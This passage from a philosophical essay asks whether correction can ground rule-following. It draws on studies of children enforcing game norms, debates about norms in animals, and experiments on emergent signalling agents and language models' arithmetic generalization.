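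The children also do more than the woman had to do when the red pepper surprised her. The child tries to make Max use the bat, though a surprised child could simply conclude that tilting the board is another way to dax. Even on Heyes's account, she keeps the pattern and tries to change the act, as Larry does with his daffodils. Heyes denies that the child needs to think of the act as incorrect, and the experiments so far don't settle this.

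### Before children can say "should"

Studies of younger children help to show that correcting others requires little language. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019) taught infants a simple game-like action and report that the infants corrected people who did something else. Children don't usually begin to talk about how "one" does things until about their third birthday. Brandl and colleagues also cite a 2003 study by Koenig and Echols, in which 16-month-olds corrected adults who used the wrong word for a common object. A child who does that already sorts things into kinds and treats someone else's sorting as mistaken, well before she can explain why something counts as a shoe, for example.

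Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, studied even younger infants, aged 11 months. They measured the infants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The infants seemed surprised when a group disapproved of someone who had behaved like everyone else, or welcomed someone who had behaved differently. Apparently, the infants expected approval to go with conformity. But expecting others to react this way doesn't show that the infants themselves thought either individual had made a mistake.

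So children probably enforce conceptual goals before they can state the rules involved. A shared basic biological goal could explain part of this. Human infants depend on other people, and a need to belong might make a child care whether everyone does things the same way. But that need can't explain why using the bat is daxing and tilting the board isn't, since children could belong just as well if everyone tilted the board. The child learns that distinction from the adult, who already has the concept. This account of how one child learns isn't circular, but it can't explain how the first corrections began.

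### Sorting by colour or by shape

Most of these children came from European cities, and the offender was usually a puppet. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues studied 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, from the cities of Leipzig, Pune and La Plata to rural communities in Kenya, Namibia, Bolivia and Argentina. In a video in their own language, a man told the children how to play a game of sorting wooden blocks onto two sticks. Half the children learned to sort by colour and half by shape. Each child who acted as observer first watched a player who had learned the same rule, then one who had learned the other rule. Neither the observer nor the second player knew that their videos had differed.

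Observers intervened about three and a half times as often when the rules conflicted. On average, they intervened more in that condition in all eight societies. The Haiǁom of Namibia, who lived by hunting and gathering until recently, intervened most, although the researchers had expected them to intervene least. Leipzig children intervened least and were the only group whose estimates for the two conditions overlapped. The earlier findings are therefore unlikely to be due to Germans being especially fond of rules.

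The way children objected varied more. In the five rural societies they used commands much more than references to the rule, while in the cities they used both about equally. If we counted only words like "should" as evidence of a standard, we would have to conclude that the rural children had a weaker grasp of the game, and nothing else suggests that they did. This is also a reason not to dismiss two-year-olds' commands as evidence.

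Each player in this game played as he or she had learned to. The observers met someone who played differently and treated the difference as a mistake, which is the step that Pettit's humanoids had to take when they began to teach one another. The children took this step readily, but they had learned their way from a video that presented it as how one plays the game, so they had reason to think there was only one way. Pettit's account would lead us to expect that they would then look for something that had hindered one of the two children, but they seldom did, and they hardly ever mentioned what the other child might not know.

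Of the 188 players, 20 switched to the observer's rule. Observers had intervened about 22 times on average with these players and about nine times with the rest. Those who switched may have decided that they were wrong, or they may just have wanted to be left alone. The conflict always came second in the experiment, so the observers may have felt freer to speak by then, though earlier studies without a fixed order found the same kind of difference. The children's corrections show how widespread the practice is, but they don't show what it could develop from, because these children were old enough to follow many rules already.

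### What would count as a norm among animals

Other animals might show what correction looks like when no adults have rules, but researchers disagree about what to look for. Some think social norms require shared intentions, others think they require beliefs about what other people think one ought to do, and Birch connects them with the control of skilled action. Observers can't easily check for any of these in wild animals.

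*In search of animal normativity*, by Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, therefore suggests looking first for a normative regularity, "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community". The animals must behave alike, partly because of how others in the group respond. The mental abilities behind the pattern can be studied later. Research on animal culture progressed in the same way, once biologists stopped insisting that culture required teaching and imitation and began to document local traditions.

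In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes gives the example of vervet monkeys, which may adopt the food preferences of a group they join. This alone could be copying. It would be normative, in her undemanding sense, if the newcomers changed because the residents rewarded them for eating the local food or punished them for eating something else. The residents wouldn't need to think of their food as the usual one, or intend to make anyone conform. In *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, Monsó and Moore (2023) call the parts of Heyes's account compliance, enforcement and commentary. Only commentary, in which people judge what is appropriate, needs language.

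Such a regularity would be a very minimal corrective practice. The residents would be changing what newcomers do, but they might only want to drive off an annoying stranger. To find out whether animals enforce conceptual goals, we also have to ask what the enforcer gains from it.

An animal that objects only when it loses out needs no standard beyond its own interests. Cleaner fish, for example, feed in pairs on the skin of larger fish, and a male chases his partner if she bites off the larger fish's mucus. He presumably loses a meal if the larger fish leaves. Capuchin monkeys have objected to getting less than a neighbour, but *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* points out that it is unclear whether any non-human primate minds getting more. Children sometimes mind getting more as well as getting less.

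Sceptics point out that there is little evidence that chimpanzees punish offences against others. But Westra and colleagues mention some reports of bystanders stepping in with no obvious stake, including third-party punishment in chimpanzees and vervets, and chimpanzees and pigtailed macaques breaking up other animals' fights. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes* argues instead that apes step in to calm a situation that could hurt them too, and that they show no sign of norms belonging to a group. Researchers also disagree about how much punishment by bystanders matters. Some consider it central to having norms, but Birch considers it one of many activities that norms can regulate, so its absence would prove little.

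### Attacks on infants

The best-known case is how chimpanzees respond when another chimpanzee handles an infant roughly or seems about to kill it. Some researchers take these responses as evidence of a rule against infanticide. Westra and colleagues cite observations and experiments that Rudolf von Rohr and others published in 2011 and 2015.

Even a strong reaction to an attack doesn't show that the animal thinks the attacker has done wrong. In 2017, Schlingloff and Moore criticised the behavioural evidence for norms in chimpanzees, and these reactions have other possible explanations. An infant's screams may distress any adult that hears them, and a mother has good reason to watch an animal that kills infants. A bystander that rushed in to stop the attack could be protecting its own young or relatives. Basic biological goals and discrimination would explain all of this, even if the animals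 didn't classify the attack as forbidden.

Customs with no obvious use would be better evidence. In one group of chimpanzees, some began wearing a blade of grass in the ear. No bodily need could make a bare ear a mistake, so if the others threatened those who went without, that would be much closer to the daxing game. But the custom might spread by copying alone, and it is a normative regularity only if the others' reactions help to keep it going. The evidence therefore tends to be weak, because the things animals clearly object to, such as a cheating partner, usually threaten something they need, while their arbitrary customs show conformity without clear signs of enforcement.

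Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), who support the idea of animal norms, call the evidence "only suggestive" in *Human and nonhuman norms*, though they think many of the mechanisms behind human norms also exist in other animals.

Rakoczy and colleagues kept Max's act the same and changed only whether it was a mistake, so they could rule out a simple dislike of tilting boards. A field observer who sees a chimpanzee attack an infant can't arrange for the same attack to be acceptable elsewhere. But field observers can record whether animals correct one another when nobody has set them up to do so, and whether this keeps a custom going for years. The puppet experiments lasted a few minutes and began with a warm-up in which the puppet made obvious mistakes for the child to correct. Schmidt and colleagues excluded the few children who never helped or corrected the puppet.

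For chimpanzees, the two methods could be combined. Suppose two neighbouring groups crack nuts with different tools that work equally well, and a female moves from one group to the other. If the residents interfered when she used her old tool near them, but left her alone when she used it among her former companions, neither hunger nor a general dislike of the tool would explain the difference. They might still just dislike seeing it used at home. It would be stronger evidence of rule-following if a resident picked up the wrong tool and put it down before anyone reacted.

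## Artificial agents that classify but have no biological needs

Computer programs can help show what correction achieves in a learner that has no basic biological goals. A chimpanzee that interferes with a newcomer's tool may be serving a bodily need that observers have missed, but on most accounts programs feel no hunger or pain. They can still learn to sort things and do arithmetic, largely through correction. A training procedure compares their output with a target and adjusts them to reduce the difference.

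### Two agents and six signals

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, gave pairs of simple programs, or agents, a task that neither could do alone. Each agent begins a ten-step round with a private state, which is 0, 1 or 2, and a second number from 0 to 5, called its context. It sees its state only at the start and never sees its partner's. At every step it must choose one action that is right for its own state and another that is right for its partner's. The right action for the partner's state is the remainder when the sum of that state, the agent's own context and the step number is divided by 3. For example, if the partner's state is 2, the agent's context is 4 and the step number is 3, the sum is 9 and the right action is 0.

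At each step, an agent can send its partner one of six meaningless signals or stay silent. The agents share a reward that depends on both of them acting correctly, and each receives a small penalty for sending a signal. "Reward" means only a number the training procedure tries to increase. The reward doesn't specify which signal should stand for which state.

In all ten pairs that Wu and Xiao trained, the signals came to carry information about the sender's own state. Agents then acted correctly on their partner's state 91.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent without signals, the rate expected from guessing. No two pairs developed the same code. When Wu and Xiao matched senders with receivers from other pairs, the signals gave almost no help on average, and in 51 of 90 combinations they made performance worse.

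Other researchers had already produced codes in similar ways. *The rise and evolution of a referential code in populations of bee-like agents* (2026) credits Brian Skyrms with showing in 2010 that signalling conventions can arise without prior agreement. The newer finding is about correction. Each agent received an echo, a copy of its last signal, but noise replaced about a quarter of these copies with a random signal. After a wrong echo, agents were more likely to signal again, by 12 percentage points on average. The effect appeared in all ten pairs, though it was tiny in some. When the researchers forced an error early in the round, the signal that followed helped the partner act correctly.

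In a control experiment, agents received copies of their signals from a different round. They communicated about as well as the other agents but did not develop this response, so having a feedback line was not enough to produce it. Wu and Xiao could also tell from an agent's internal state which signal it had selected, even when noise had changed the signal it sent. They conclude that the agent compares the echo with what it "meant" to say. They contrast the agent with a thermostat, whose setting comes from a person.

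The young zebra finch is a closer comparison. Like the finch, the agent can detect when its output differs from what it was set to produce. But if it selects signal 4 when the pair's code calls for signal 2, an accurate echo of signal 4 will not reveal the mistake.

### Whether the reward supplies the standard

Wu and Xiao claim that consistent, publicly checkable use of signs can emerge "without presupposing the rule". They leave open whether the agents follow a rule or merely act in accord with one, because they think the answer depends on one's philosophical commitments. They also say the task reward supplies the practice in which correct and incorrect uses differ.

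The reward directly fixes only which actions are right. The right signal for state 2 depends on how the partner has come to respond, so ten pairs could end up with ten different codes. The claim is therefore correct about the signals. Nobody had a rule for them beforehand, yet a signal can be wrong because it can lead the partner to the wrong action. The fourth step of the circularity argument says that conceptual goals already depend on a rule. The signals count against that step, but only if the agents have a conceptual goal. They may be more like the pigeon at the triangular doors, whose goal is acquired but needs no concept.

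The standard for actions, by contrast, comes from a formula that Wu and Xiao could write because they can add. Their experiment explains how a pair of agents gets a code, but like an account of one child's lessons, it does not explain how rule-following began, since people who already followed rules set the task. The agents' states also arrive already sorted, each on its own input line, so an agent never has to decide whether something is a borderline case of state 2. The experiment therefore concerns how signs become attached to categories, not how categories get their boundaries.

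The agents didn't learn the formula either. When the researchers gave them contexts 6, 7 and 8, which were not in their training, they chose the right action about as often as they would have by guessing. This is not a fair test of addition, because nothing in the setup indicates that the input line for 7 represents one more than the line for 6. It does show that the standard in the reward applies to cases that the agents did not learn to answer in training.

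### Adding longer numbers

A language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. In their October preprint *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) compare a model's training examples with Jones's past sums, which fitted both plus and quus.

One set of experiments tested models on longer sums than those they were trained on. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6 per cent of such sums right. Its score fell to 13.6 per cent with numbers one or two digits longer, and to 2.3 per cent with three or four more digits.

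Training had corrected the model on sums of up to 30 digits, but this did little to settle what it would do with 34, which makes it a small example of the objection from finitude. What the learner brings to its training also matters, as Ginsborg argued about the child who counts by twos. Another model, Qwen3-0.6B, got none of the longest sums right after ordinary training. When the researchers gave it a way to keep track of which column each digit belonged to, it got 34.2 per cent right, although this gave it no information about carrying.

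Lucie-7B's failure on long sums doesn't show that it learned something like quus. A person who means quus answers 5 because she is following her rule, whereas the model may only be losing its place in the sum. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has acquired the rule to get worse gradually as numbers grow, so they take the sudden collapse in accuracy as a sign that the models haven't acquired it. But they acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate trouble with adding from trouble with representing long numbers. As with Smith, we would still need a reason to call some of the model's dispositions its rule and the rest its mistakes.

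### Correct sums without the supplied rule

Barman and colleagues then tested ten models in ways that distinguish getting an answer from using a rule. They used 214 pairs of school word problems. In one problem, a woman gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write a formula for her income, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to a problem about a laboratory's ceramic blanks that had the same structure.

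Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved the second problems about equally well, 91.6 and 90.2 per cent of the time. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. Extending the range of the numbers reduced these scores to 43.5 and 30.4 per cent. Even with a correct formula, Qwen3-32B did not always answer correctly. It wrote 191 correct formulas and solved 181 of the matching problems with the original numbers, but only 90 with the extended ones.

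In the most revealing test, the models were given a rule for adding column by column and had to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those. The other 66 answers matched the result the rule gives, even though the model hadn't applied the rule correctly. A correct sum is therefore poor evidence that a particular rule guided the model. Some rule may still have guided it, just as a pupil told to add in columns may find the answer by another method and then fill in the columns badly.

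These scores are also weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026, because the main models tested, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, date from 2024 and 2025. But better scores would not answer Kripke's sceptic, who can redefine quus to differ from plus only for numbers longer than any tested. Barman and colleagues make the same point about finite tests in general, and it applies to their own tests. The results support the claim that correction alone doesn't fix a rule for every case, but they don't show whether correcting something requires a goal, or whether a conceptual goal requires a rule.

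### Evidence from inside a model

Behaviour can't settle what guides a system, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a huge database. In their *Philosophy Compass* survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out that language models are not literally like this. They produce text that does not occur in their training data, and they can memorise only a limited amount.

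They recommend changing something inside a model and seeing how its behaviour changes. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" might have used the fact that "keys" is plural, or some cruder cue. In one study they describe, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity. The model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so the information had helped it produce the right verbs.

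This experiment, like Adams and Dickinson's with rats, changes something that guidance would depend on. It is good evidence that the model is sensitive to what a rule requires, but not that it has accepted the rule in Boghossian's sense.

### Conformity and commitment

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that language models conform to regularities without following rules. The commentary appeared in the first issue of its journal, so the journal has no track record, but the argument is a clear application of Brandom's view that concepts require a practice of giving and asking for reasons. Sambrotta accepts that training includes correction, some of it from human feedback. But adults who correct a child hold her answerable for what she said, while in his view training a model only changes which words it is likely to produce.

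Millière and Buckner have a strong reply to the last point. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because a model learned by predicting words, it can do nothing else. A description of how a system learned is not a full description of what it can now do. We could also describe a child's lessons as changes in the connections between her neurons, but this would not show that she had failed to learn a rule.

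Sambrotta can answer that his objection concerns a model's standing, not its abilities. Fenoglio (2026) develops this answer in *Asymmetric Communication*. He says that making a commitment requires a position in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction one another, and adds, "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". He discusses research in which models predict some of their own behaviour and report, unreliably, on their internal states. He denies that this gives them such a position, but leaves open whether future institutions could give them one.

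This protects the view from contrary evidence, but it also means that a model's poor performance can't support it. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) took Claude Sonnet's answer about banning AI boyfriends and girlfriends, then gave the model a finding that conflicted with it. The model could talk about revising its view, but Muhammad writes that it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". A single answer is weak evidence, and even if the model had withdrawn its claim perfectly, that would not have shown commitment by Fenoglio's criterion.

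If Sambrotta is right, correction produces rule-followers only when the people who correct already treat one another as answerable. He thus reaches nearly the same conclusion as the circularity argument without using its division of goals. But he also has difficulty explaining how anyone first came to be answerable to anyone else.

### Standards from outside

Enactive theories of mind hold that an organism's standards come from its need to keep itself going. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether its criteria of success are its own. They think language models fail on both counts, because people's texts and labels determine what counts as success. Reinforcement learning, the method that produced the two-agent codes, comes closer because an agent acts and adjusts to the results, but they don't regard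 it as equivalent to what organisms do.

Okrent holds that a reward has to be something the creature wants or needs. This supports them, since a higher number gives an untrained program nothing it wants or needs. If this is right, the agents have no goal of their own that their corrections serve, so they can't be a counterexample to the first step of the circularity argument, that every correction is relative to a goal.

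The best reply is that a standard can come from outside and still be the agent's own. The finch learns his song from his father, and a person learns from others what a tomato is. Wu and Xiao can add that their agents learned which signal to send and that no designer chose it for them. Rafiee and Sutton could answer that an organism may die if it fails, while a program loses nothing by sending the wrong signal.

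Artificial agents have no basic biological goals because they have no biological needs, but this doesn't show that they can't have goals that involve concepts. If the third step of the argument is correct, human needs are too coarse to fix the boundaries of people's concepts, so a machine's lack of needs isn't enough to show that it can't have concepts.

Some philosophers think that conceptual understanding might not depend on feeling. Sambrotta mentions such proposals, citing Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (*Asian Journal of Philosophy*, April 2026). In Brandom's terms, sentience is animals' purposeful awareness of their surroundings, and sapience is the ability to understand and use concepts. If sapience can exist without sentience, a system could have conceptual goals without basic biological ones, and accounts that start with a hungry animal would describe only one way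 of coming to have conceptual goals.

Sambrotta replies that models mainly lack accountability, whether or not they can feel. A defender of sapience without sentience could respond that people already challenge what models say and ask them to correct it, and that a kind of accountability might develop from this. But even a model that came to understand concepts this way would have learned from text written by people who already had them.
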